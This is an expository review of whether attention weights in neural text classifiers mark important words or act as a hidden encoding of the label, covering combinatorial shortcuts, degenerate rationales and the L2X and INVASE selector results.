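# Attention in text classifiers: picking out important words or adding another layer of encoding

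## How an attention layer classifies text, and the two readings of its weights

Text classification means giving a piece of writing a label from a fixed list. A film review may be labelled positive or negative, a news story world or business, and a medical abstract a randomised trial or a systematic review. Many neural networks that classify text contain an attention layer. This layer computes a number for each word, called its attention weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The layer uses them to take a weighted average of the vectors that represent the words, and the rest of the network predicts a label from that average.

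An attention layer gives each word one weight, so a heat map can display the weights by shading each word. The layer can learn to pick out the words whose content decides the label, and people naturally read the dark words in a heat map this way. But it can also learn to act as a further stage of encoding, where the pattern of weights itself holds information about the label and the rest of the network uses that pattern, so the darkest word may have had little to do with the outcome.

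The difference matters most when someone acts on the attention map. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program reached its result. They write that an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program may be the worst case.

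### The classifier, step by step

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) describes the design that most of the experiments on this question share. Given the text "the film was dull", the network first replaces each token (a word or a piece of a word) with an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that is similar for words used in similar ways. At this point "dull" has the same vector in every sentence.

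Next, a recurrent encoder reads the embeddings one at a time and updates a running summary at each step. Usually there are two encoders, one running left to right and the other right to left, and joining their outputs at position i gives the hidden state h_i. Each hidden state belongs to one token but has information from the others mixed in. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced this form of attention, describes each such vector as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on nearby words. So h_4, the vector for "dull", can also contain some information about "film", and a large weight on position 4 applies to that mixture.

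The attention layer then gives every hidden state a score:

u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)

score_i = u_i · c

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors b and c, which then stay the same for every text. The tanh function keeps each entry of u_i between −1 and 1, and the dot product of u_i with c is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, call c the "context vector". Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, point out that most authors use that name for the weighted average that the layer passes on, and this report does the same.

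A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

α_i = exp(u_i · c) / Σ_j exp(u_j · c)

Suppose the scores for "the film was dull" are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by 2.72. No weight reaches zero, and the weights add up to 1 even if no word in the text bears on the label. A heat map shaded relative to the largest weight will therefore nearly always show at least one dark word. Uniform attention, the baseline in which every token in a text of T tokens gets a weight of 1/T, would give each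 word here 0.25. In a film review of 179 tokens, the average length in one much-used collection, it would give each token less than 0.006.

The context vector is the average of the hidden states under these weights:

h_α = Σ_i α_i h_i = 0.08 h_1 + 0.22 h_2 + 0.08 h_3 + 0.61 h_4

An output layer with learned weights θ takes the dot product θ · h_α and squeezes it into a probability. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the quantity that decides the label splits up by token:

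θ · h_α = Σ_i α_i (θ · h_i)

Each token's contribution is thus its attention weight times θ · h_i, which measures how far its hidden state leans towards one label. Suppose positive values favour the label "positive" and the four values of θ · h_i are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −3. Then "dull" contributes 0.61 × −3, or about −1.8, the total is about −1.9, and the probability of a positive review is 0.13. In this case, the word with the largest weight on the heat map also contributes the most. If θ · h_i had been 0 for "dull" and −8 for "film", the total would have been much the same, but nearly all of it would have come from "film", which has a weight of only 0.22. The heat map would not have changed, because it shows the attention weights but not θ · h_i.

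Training does not correct for this. It usually adjusts the encoder, W, b, c and θ together to raise the probability of the correct label, and the objective has no term that rewards weights that mark important words. Any meaning the weights acquire is a by-product, so settling the matter takes experiments and theory.

### Where the habit of reading weights as importance came from

Attention started in machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the source sentence as a single vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues let the network compute a new set of weights over the source words for each word of the translation. They described each weight as the probability that the target word is aligned to, or translated from, that source word. Plotted as a grid, the weights resemble the word alignment a bilingual person would draw.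 When the network translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it puts the most weight on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne". Bahdanau and colleagues read such plots as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each word of the output.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, also called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment" between input and output, such as translation or summarisation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote this line as the common view in the field but omit the words about alignment. Sentiment classification is a single-sequence task, so it has no alignment to check. The classifier described above takes one text and computes one set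 of weights for one label, scoring every token against the same fixed vector c.

By then, Yang and colleagues had already applied attention heat maps to documents. They used attention twice, over words to build a vector for each sentence and over sentences to build one for the document, and wrote that this shows which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Their maps of restaurant reviews shade words like "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". They also plotted the weight on the word "good" separately for each star rating. The weight tends to be low in one-star reviews and rises with the rating, while the weight on "bad" does the reverse. Yang and colleagues concluded that the network captures how much a word matters in its context, since "good" in a negative review may only be part of "not good". That is a reasonable interpretation, but if the weight on "good" rises with the rating,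 the weight is itself a clue to the rating, even without the word's meaning.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) then built the transformer, a network based on self-attention, in *Attention Is All You Need*. In self-attention, each token has its own set of weights over the tokens of the same text, and the resulting weighted average becomes its new vector. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, side by side and stacks them in layers, so a single text yields many sets of weights. Vaswani and colleagues add that, as a "side benefit", self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

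Transformers and large language models now lead text classification, according to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024). But much of the debate about attention concerns recurrent classifiers with one attention layer on top, the design used in many of the studies surveyed in *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues). Researchers still use attention weights to explain the predictions of newer models. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation of its model's predictions, and tests this by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the predictions change.

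### The selection reading and the encoding reading

On the selection reading, high attention weights mark the words whose content the prediction is based on. Vashishth and colleagues state this as a testable claim: "inputs with high attention weights are responsible for model output." On this reading, the layer is a filter that lets through words like "dull" and holds back words like "the", and the downstream part (everything in the network after the attention layer) classifies the text from what remains. Jain and Wallace give the kind of example that makes this reading attractive, a heat map of a hostile film review that highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time".

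They also say that if the picture is right, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a correspondingly different prediction. We can add that deleting the most heavily weighted word should usually change the output more than deleting some other word, and that tokens with no bearing on the label, such as full stops, should get little weight.

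Bai, Liang and colleagues propose the encoding reading in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2021). They use the word "mask" for any weights or switches that a network applies to its input features before prediction, including soft attention weights and hard yes-or-no selections. They argue that masks "may work as another kind of 'encoding layers'". On this view, the pattern of weights is a further learned representation of the text and need not mark important words.

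An attention layer can encode the label in its weights because it computes the scores from hidden states, each of which already summarises much of the text. The scoring step can therefore respond to the likely label before any averaging, and distribute the weights differently for positive and negative texts. If the difference survives the averaging, the rest of the classifier can recover the label from it. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, the weight falls on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are.

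If a layer works this way, a person who saw only the weights, and not the words, could guess the label far better than chance. The layer could put heavy weights on commas or articles, if it did so more often for one class than for the other. The weights would agree with other measures of importance partly by coincidence.

Changing the attention weights and checking the prediction does little to distinguish the two readings, because both imply that the prediction should change. If the weights pick out important words, new weights select different words, and if they help encode the text, new weights alter the encoding. A prediction that barely changes counts against both readings for that network, because it suggests the layer contributes little in either way. The 2019 dispute between Jain and Wallace and their critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*), was largely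 about what such changes can prove.

Both readings can also be true of the same layer. The weight of 0.61 on "dull" brings negative content into the average. If training has also made the weights sharply peaked in negative reviews and flat in positive ones, the downstream part may use both the word and the peak. The heat map would then be only partly right as a picture of which words matter. The balance between the two roles can differ between data sets, and between two training runs on the same data.

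### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating these properties, since an explanation can have one without the other.

Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is an invented heat map that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking maps would go with the correct answers, even though the marked words had played no special part in producing any answer.

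An explanation that looks absurd can still describe a classifier well. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. They applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This was still a good account of the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

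When people rate how helpful a heat map is, their ratings measure its plausibility. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each classify 200 article abstracts with words highlighted by a transformer's attention weights. The experts found the highlights of little help, with average ratings peaking at around 3 on a five-point scale, while the model's stated probability scored above 4. The ratings also depended on how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, a shaded background averaged 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, though the weights came from the same model. Five people are a small sample, and neither a low nor a high rating shows whether the highlighted words were the right ones.

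If the selection reading is right, the attention map faithfully shows which words mattered. To test this, researchers need measures of importance that do not come from the attention weights. Besides LIME, they mostly use two. Gradient importance is how much the label's score changes when a word's vector changes very slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied it to sentiment classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. Erasure importance, which Li and colleagues described in 2016, is the change in the probability of the correct label when one removes the word.

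These measures also have faults. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients of a simple recurrent network put all the emphasis on the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, so the first clause must have affected the result. When attention and gradients assign different importance to a word, the difference alone does not show which is wrong.

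## How attention weights can carry the label themselves

A combinatorial shortcut can work with as few as two tokens, neither of which has anything to do with the label.

### A label sent through two meaningless tokens

Suppose every text in a data set contains the same two extra tokens, A and B. They appear in positive and negative texts alike, so their presence reveals nothing about the label. Call θ · h_i, a token's lean towards one label, its value, and suppose the value is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. In a positive text, the attention layer puts 0.9 of the weight on A and 0.1 on B. In a negative text it does the reverse. The totals that decide the label are then:

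positive text: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = +0.08

negative text: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.08

The sign of the total gives the label, although no content word has contributed to the total. All the information about the label is in how the attention weight divides between A and B.

A total of 0.08 gives a probability of only 0.52, but training can enlarge θ. If the two values grow to +5 and −5, the same weights give totals of +4 and −4, and the probability of the correct label rises to 0.98. The weights can also encode degrees of confidence. With a weight of a on A and 1 − a on B, the total at the original values is 0.2a − 0.1, which is zero for an even split and moves steadily towards one label as the split becomes more uneven.

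If A and B had the same value, the attention weights could not carry the label. The weights add up to 1, so a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1 whatever the weights are. The same is true for a text of any length if all its tokens have equal values.

A heat map of this network would be dark at A in positive texts and dark at B in negative ones. The map would be accurate in that A's vector supplies most of the total in a positive text, but it would not show which words elsewhere in the text, perhaps "superb" or "dull", caused the weight to land on A or B.

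In the extreme case that Bai and colleagues describe, A and B are the first and last words of the text. An average doesn't depend on word order, so a network that averages word vectors can tell these two words apart only if their vectors differ. Bai and colleagues give two reasons why the vectors would differ. Different words tend to occur at different positions, so a typical first word has a different vector from a typical last word. Many networks also add information about position to each vector. The vectors from a recurrent encoder can reflect position too, since at the first word the left-to-right half has read only one token.

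### Why ordinary training permits the shortcut

Bai and colleagues trace the problem to the way training pairs texts with masks. Let X be the word vectors of a text, M the mask, and X⊙M the word vectors multiplied by their weights. The label Y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The downstream part receives X⊙M and estimates E(Y | X⊙M), the expected label given the masked input, which here equals the probability that the text is positive.

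For a particular text x with label y, they define the ideal explanation as the mask m that gives the smallest loss:

m* = argmin_m L(E(Y | x⊙m), y)

The loss L is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The target y can be the true label or the output of another model that someone wants to explain.

Take the negative text "the film was dull" and a mask that lets only one word through. Suppose the probability that a text is positive is 0.5 given only "the" and 0.1 given only "dull". The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is 0.69 if the mask shows "the" and 0.11 if it shows "dull", so the ideal mask selects "dull", as expected under the selection reading.

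This only works if the estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average for any pairing of text and mask. Showing the downstream part every text under every mask would achieve this, but there are about seven quadrillion ways to select 10 words from a 179-token review. Drawing the masks at random also works, because a random mask has no connection with the text, just as a randomised medical trial assigns treatments without regard to who the patients are.

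Ordinary training does neither of these things. The attention layer computes the mask from the text, so the downstream part sees each text only with its own mask. Bai and colleagues compare this to a non-randomised experiment, using uranium mining as an example. Miners tend to be stronger than other people to begin with, so researchers who only compared lifespans could find that miners live as long as anyone else and wrongly conclude that mining does no harm. In the classifier, the mask corresponds to the treatment, and the text determines which mask is applied.

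Suppose the attention layer has begun to highlight the first word of positive texts and the last word of negative ones. The downstream part now receives an opening "the" only when the text is positive, so it learns to give that input a probability of being positive near 1, say 0.99, where an unbiased estimate would be 0.5. For the positive text "the film was superb", highlighting "the" now gives a loss of 0.01. If nine in ten texts with "superb" are positive, highlighting "superb" gives a loss of 0.11. Because the uninformative word gives the lower loss, further training of the attention layer strengthens the pattern, which makes the downstream part's estimate even more lopsided.

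Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* for networks that make hard selections. In these networks, a selector chooses some words and hides the rest, and a predictor receives only the chosen words. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the review is positive. But if the selector chooses full stops only from positive reviews, every full stop the predictor receives comes from a positive review. In their notation, a predictor trained on the selections learns P(Y, Z | g), the joint distribution of labels and selected words given a particular selector g. Earlier work had treated this as P(Y, Z), the distribution in the data. Even in a perfectly clean data set, a word that is independent of the label can depend on it among the selections.

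### The experiment with four default tokens

To check whether training finds such shortcuts, Bai and colleagues built a classifier much like the example with A and B. They used IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 training examples, and added four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The attention layer could put weight only on these tokens and the first five tokens of the review. Its query, the vector it compares with each token to compute the scores, summarised the whole review.

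Bai and colleagues used published GloVe word vectors and kept them fixed during training, so the network could not store information about the label in the vectors of the default tokens. For the downstream part, they tried both simple pooling, which adds up the weighted vectors, and a recurrent convolutional network, which also accounts for their order. They trained each version for 25 passes over the data and averaged the results of 10 runs. The table gives the share of attention that each default token received on the training reviews, with uniform attention over the nine available tokens for comparison.

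| Downstream part | Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Pooling | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| Position-aware | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Position-aware | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |
| Uniform attention | either | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 44.4% |

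With pooling, the network used A for positive reviews and B, C and D for negative ones. On positive reviews, the position-aware network instead put 83% of the weight on the review's own opening words, and its default tokens got well under half of what uniform attention would have given them. Bai and colleagues write that the models placed more than half of the attention on default tokens, but for this network that is true only with both classes taken together, and the share is then just 51%. The label can still be read from its weights, because the default tokens' share rises from 17% on positive reviews to 85% on negative ones.

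Token A received much of the weight in positive reviews, while B, C and D received it in negative ones. A defender of the selection reading could argue that the attention layer had nothing worth selecting, but that would not explain this difference. The first five words of a review are often something like "I saw this film when", and the weights must add up to 1 even when no word is informative. That could explain why meaningless tokens received so much weight, but if it were the only reason, the division among the default tokens should have been about the same for both classes.

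The default tokens were not perfectly neutral. In GloVe, "A" lies slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three lie slightly closer to "bad". Bai and colleagues suggest this is why separate runs settled on the same tokens. If the direction had varied between runs, averaging 10 runs would have hidden the pattern. But the asymmetry also made the shortcut easier to start. An output layer that has learned to treat "good" as positive will give "A" a small positive value before "A" has any role as a signal. The +0.1 and −0.1 above are initial values of this kind. The experiment does not show how easily a network would find a shortcut through tokens whose vectors lean neither way.

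A larger limitation is that the attention layer could reach only five of a review's own words, while its query had information about all of them. The rest of the review could therefore influence the prediction almost only through the attention weights. An ordinary classifier can put weight on "dull" wherever it occurs, so it has much less need to encode the label in the weights. The figures also come from the training set, because Bai and colleagues wanted to show how the models fit their data. These figures measure where the weight went, not how accurate the classifiers were. The experiment thus shows that training can find a combinatorial shortcut when the attention layer has little direct access to the text, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary classifiers.

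Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary conditions because words could be selected from the whole review. It used L2X, a method for explaining an existing classifier. L2X trains a selector to choose a fixed number of words from which a second network can reproduce the classifier's output. Bai and colleagues also gave the selector the output it was supposed to explain. They then ran the original classifier on only the selected words, with padding in place of the others, and checked whether its prediction changed.

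On IMDB, with 10 words selected, agreement fell from 89.2% without the extra input to 48.8% with it, about what guessing would achieve with two classes. On Yelp reviews, with five words, it fell from 88.2% to 77.8%. The selector often chose words like "and", or rare words such as "Aussie" that the vocabulary merges into a single "unknown" token. A shortcut explains this well, because the second network was trained together with the selector and could learn what its choices stood for. The original classifier was not, so it could only treat the selected words as "and" and "unknown". But the extra input raised agreement on two image data sets, from 91.4% to 94.9% and from 77.3% to 85.3%. Giving a selector the label makes a shortcut easy, but the selector may also use the label to find better evidence for it.

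### What the shortcut requires

For the weights to carry the label, token scores have to depend on more of the text than the tokens themselves. Suppose the attention layer scored each token from its own embedding alone. A and B would then have the same scores, s_A and s_B, in every text, and the ratio of their weights would always be exp(s_A − s_B). The layer could not give A more weight in positive texts and B more in negative ones. Their combined share of the weight could still shrink when a high-scoring word such as "dull" appeared, but "dull" would then be in the average and appear dark on the heat map.

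Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, note that a network which generates masks for images can infer the class and encode it in the mask, for example with an empty mask for one class and a few arbitrary pixels for the other. In practice, they write, one can avoid this by having the mask network use only a region around each pixel about as large as the feature that distinguishes the classes. The usual recurrent text classifier has no such limit, because its attention layer scores hidden states rather than single embeddings.

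The downstream part also has to learn what the pattern of weights stands for, which it does when it trains together with the attention layer. If it had instead trained only on random masks and then stayed fixed, A would have been highlighted equally often in positive and negative texts. Its best estimate for a text showing only A would then be 0.5, and the attention layer would gain nothing by putting weight on A. If the fixed estimate were slightly off, the attention layer could still exploit the error, but the downstream part would not enlarge it. One of the two remedies that Bai and colleagues propose uses random masks in this way, and the other reweights the training examples.

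Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, took precautions against the same risk. They treat explanation as communication, in which an explainer passes on a few words from a text and a simple linear model, the "layperson", uses them to guess a classifier's prediction. Their classifiers were recurrent networks with attention, trained on IMDB among other data sets. When they trained the explainer and layperson together, they worried that the two would settle on a "trivial protocol". So they barred the explainer from sending stopwords, very common words like "the" and "of", and limited how often it saw the classifier's prediction, to 20% of the time by the end of training. These safeguards do not show how often such a protocol would have formed without them.

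Finally, the downstream part must be able to tell one pattern of weights from another. For a network that averages, this means that at least two tokens have different values. A position-aware network can also respond to where the weight falls. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise version of the idea for hard selections. They distinguish two routes by which information about the label can get from a text into an explanation: through the content of the selected inputs, and through the fact that the explanation method selected those inputs rather than others. Write x_v = a for the statement that the inputs in some subset v have the content a, and E_v = 1 for the statement that the method selected exactly that subset. An explanation encodes the label if, for some of the selections it produces,

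P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In words, learning that the method chose these inputs changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows what the inputs contain. Their example is a method that explains diagnoses by showing a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but which one appears reveals the likely diagnosis. A method that always selects the same inputs cannot encode anything in its choice. Uniform attention is the closest equivalent in a classifier with soft weights, because its weights are always the same for texts of a given length.

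### Evidence from networks that make hard selections

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that others described this failure first. Two years earlier, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, gave almost the same example of first and last words. They called the failure degeneration and warned that it may affect any selector and predictor trained together if the selector can guess the label from the full text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, gave the example of a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Bai and colleagues added an explanation based on non-randomised experiments and extended the idea to soft attention. The early work on hard selections remains important because it includes measurements.

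Zhmoginov and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the one with default tokens. They took images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and added four solid rectangles, which they called anchors, to each. A network had to produce a mask that revealed as little of the image as possible while still allowing a classifier to recognise the digit. The masks revealed the anchors and often no part of the digit, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate. When the researchers uncovered an additional random patch of each image, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Uncovering more of the image harms a classifier that identifies the digit by which areas are visible, but should not harm one that recognises the digit's shape.

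For text, the clearest figures come from Yu and colleagues' work on beer reviews. They trained selectors to choose about eight words from sentences describing a beer's appearance, and measured how well a predictor could tell from those words whether the opinion was positive. They also trained a separate predictor on the words left out. If the selector has found the words that matter, this second predictor should do poorly.

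| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the other words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that also receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A predictor with access to the full text reached 87.1%, so the selector that received a predicted label lost almost nothing in accuracy. But its choices barely overlapped with the real evidence, because accuracy on the leftover words was nearly as high as on the full text, and higher than on the words left after a random selection. Removing the ordinary selector's words, by contrast, lowered accuracy to 74.6%, well below the 83.1% for random removal, so that selector had found a good deal of real content.

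The same contrast appeared in longer reviews that covered several aspects of a beer. When the selector received a predicted label, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. Together with the L2X results, this suggests that the risk of the selection encoding the label depends on how easily the selector can obtain that label. An attention layer in an ordinary classifier falls in between, because it does not receive a predicted label but scores hidden states from which it may be able to compute one.

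Liu and colleagues argue that even an ordinary selector produces spurious signals. They trained one only to select about 10% of the words in each beer review, not to help the predictor, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments held little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But the first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, as expected if it had memorised the training set. A random selector cannot encode the label, so this result is stronger evidence of overfitting than of a code between selector and predictor.

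In a second, more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained an "attacker" to find a fragment of each review that would make the predictor output the wrong label. If a predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can fool it by selecting a full stop from a negative review. The attacks had a high success rate against ordinary predictors, but this dropped to about 50% after the predictor was trained to treat the attacker's fragments as uninformative. Some of the original successes may have been legitimate, since many reviews contain both praise and criticism and the attacker could have selected words that really supported the opposite label. Liu and colleagues also show a positive review from which the selector chose only a full stop, though they describe that example as cherry-picked.

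A mask may contain information about the label by itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tests this on images by training a classifier on masks alone, without the pixels they select. Using masks from gradient-based explanation methods, it reports accuracy of almost 80% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for full images. In photographs, however, a mask may trace the outline of a ship or a horse, which is a natural clue rather than an arbitrary code. A similar test for text would train a classifier on attention weights without the words. Success would show that the weights contain information about the label, but showing that the downstream part uses it would take a further test. For example, a weight on "good" that rises with a review's star rating could be informative without being a shortcut.

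Standard benchmarks for explanations may miss this problem. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) chose tokens that encoded a model's predictions. One method selected tokens using statistics on how strongly each is associated with each label, and used the model only to get its prediction. They then tested these explanations with EVAL-X, which is meant to detect such encoding. Explanations of 10 to 100 tokens all scored above the cutoff, so EVAL-X failed to flag them. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's highlighted words don't simply encode its prediction.

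A selection can also reveal the label when the selected words are relevant. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a large language model, to classify short constructed reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. A reader could not tell from the listed word alone that it described the film. The reviews were artificial, and a language model's written explanations differ from attention weights, but a heat map could mislead in the same way by highlighting "dull" and not the phrase that determines whether "dull" applies.

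*Hide&Seek* (2026) calls an input of this kind a switch feature and shows that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can still leak information when the data contain one. It credits Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) with discovering such leaks in jointly trained networks. Their paper, *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a selector can encode the label by its choice of a single feature. However, the examples with first and last words and with punctuation date from 2019, two years before that paper.

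## Why a selector trained together with its predictor can encode the answer

The proof in *Have We Learned to Explain?* applies to methods that train a selector and a predictor together. The selector reads the whole input before choosing which features, such as words or pixels, to show the predictor. L2X and INVASE both work this way, and their training objectives show how the choice of features can itself encode the answer.

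### How L2X and INVASE learn to select

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X. For each text, the selector should pick the k words that have the most mutual information with the output of the classifier it explains, meaning the words that do most to reduce uncertainty about it. Calculating this exactly would require the probability of each label given every possible set of k words. L2X instead estimates these probabilities with a single predictor, which receives the text with a vector of zeros in place of each unselected word. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

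E[log g(x ⊙ s, y)]

where s is the mask, g(x ⊙ s, y) is the probability the predictor gives to label y, and E is the average over the data. The user sets k in advance. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so L2X trains with random soft masks whose values lie close to 0 or 1. Afterwards it explains a text by its k highest-scoring words.

INVASE, a method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, lets the number of words vary from text to text. Its selector computes a probability for each word and then draws a yes or a no. The objective subtracts a price λ for every selected word:

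E[log g(x ⊙ s, y) − λ · (number of words selected)]

INVASE also trains a third network on the full text, which makes training less noisy but does not change which selections score best.

In both methods, g is meant to estimate the probability of the label from the content of the selected words. But its input also contains blanks that mark the positions the selector left out, and the selector chose those positions after processing the whole text.

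### One selected feature is enough

Suppose an input has D features and belongs to one of K classes, with K no larger than D. Suppose also that the input fully determines its class and that the objective penalizes each additional feature selected. Jethani and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that the best possible selector then picks at most one feature from any input. It can do so by computing the class from the full input and encoding that class in its choice of feature.

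Suppose a classifier sorts three-word news headlines into world, business and sport. The selector can show the predictor the first word of a world headline, the second word of a business headline and the third word of a sport headline.

| Headline | Class | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers sign treaty | world | Ministers, blank, blank |
| Shares fall again | business | blank, fall, blank |
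| City win again | sport | blank, blank, again |

The word "again" ends both the business headline and the sport headline, so its meaning cannot distinguish them, but a predictor that has learned the code needs only its position. Showing real evidence for the sport headline would probably take two words, because "City" could refer to a financial district and "win" to a contract. With a penalty of 0.1 per word shown, the total penalty is 0.2 for the evidence and 0.1 for the code, with the same prediction. The code's penalty falls further if the selector shows nothing for one of the classes, since the predictor can also learn to recognise three blanks.

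The general proof works by counting such patterns. With D features, D + 1 masks select at most one feature, counting the empty mask. That is enough to give every class its own mask, and the predictor can learn which mask goes with which class. Selecting more features cannot improve on a perfect prediction and incurs a larger penalty.

A similar count applies when the input leaves the label uncertain, but the selector then needs a mask for each probability it has to convey, not just for each class. In a 179-word review, 180 masks select at most one word and 16,111 select at most two, so the choice of at most two words could convey the probability of a positive label very precisely.

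Lemma 1 gives the best possible score, which training may not reach. A one-word selection isn't always a code, since "dull" alone may be good evidence. But the lemma holds even when no single feature could determine the label, and in that case the choice of feature must carry the information.

Jethani and colleagues showed that training can get very close to this. They trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked for the fewest pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of that of a network given the full image. One pixel was enough, with L2X classifying 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the network that received all 784 pixels. Since the brightness of one pixel cannot identify ten digits that reliably, the position of the selected pixel must encode the digit.

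### Degenerate rationales

Researchers in text classification call the selected words a rationale. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard design, which dates from 2016. The selector outputs a 0 or 1 for each token, and the selector and predictor minimise the same prediction loss. Extra loss terms usually favour short, unbroken passages. This design is close to the setting of Lemma 1, and the degeneration that Yu and colleagues described in 2019 is an example of the same failure.

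*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that a network selecting whole sentences degenerated in most cases. It tended to signal the class by the position of the selected sentence, as in the headline code, and the first sentence tended to be involved. The paper's remedy was to divide each document into tenths and discard any saved version of the network whose selections for different classes diverged by more than 20% in any tenth. This rule can catch codes based on position, but it would miss a selector that marked one class with commas and another with full stops in the same part of the text.

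The predictor never receives the unselected words, but the selector does, and in a degenerate model its choice of words passes information about the unselected ones to the predictor. A person who sees a rationale therefore cannot conclude that the other words made no difference, although Liu and colleagues list the certainty that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction as a strength of this design. The difficulty remains with newer encoders. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that these designs select poor rationales when they use pre-trained language models.

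### Features that only decide which other features matter

Some features affect a label only by determining which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features and give the example of troponin, a marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The troponin level matters for every patient, because a doctor needs it to know which image to rely on.

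By Lemma 2, the best-scoring selector leaves such features out if each branch of the decision relies on a different set of features. For example, a selector might show the heart scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer whether troponin is abnormal from which image it receives, so showing the troponin level as well would increase the penalty for selecting more features without improving the prediction.

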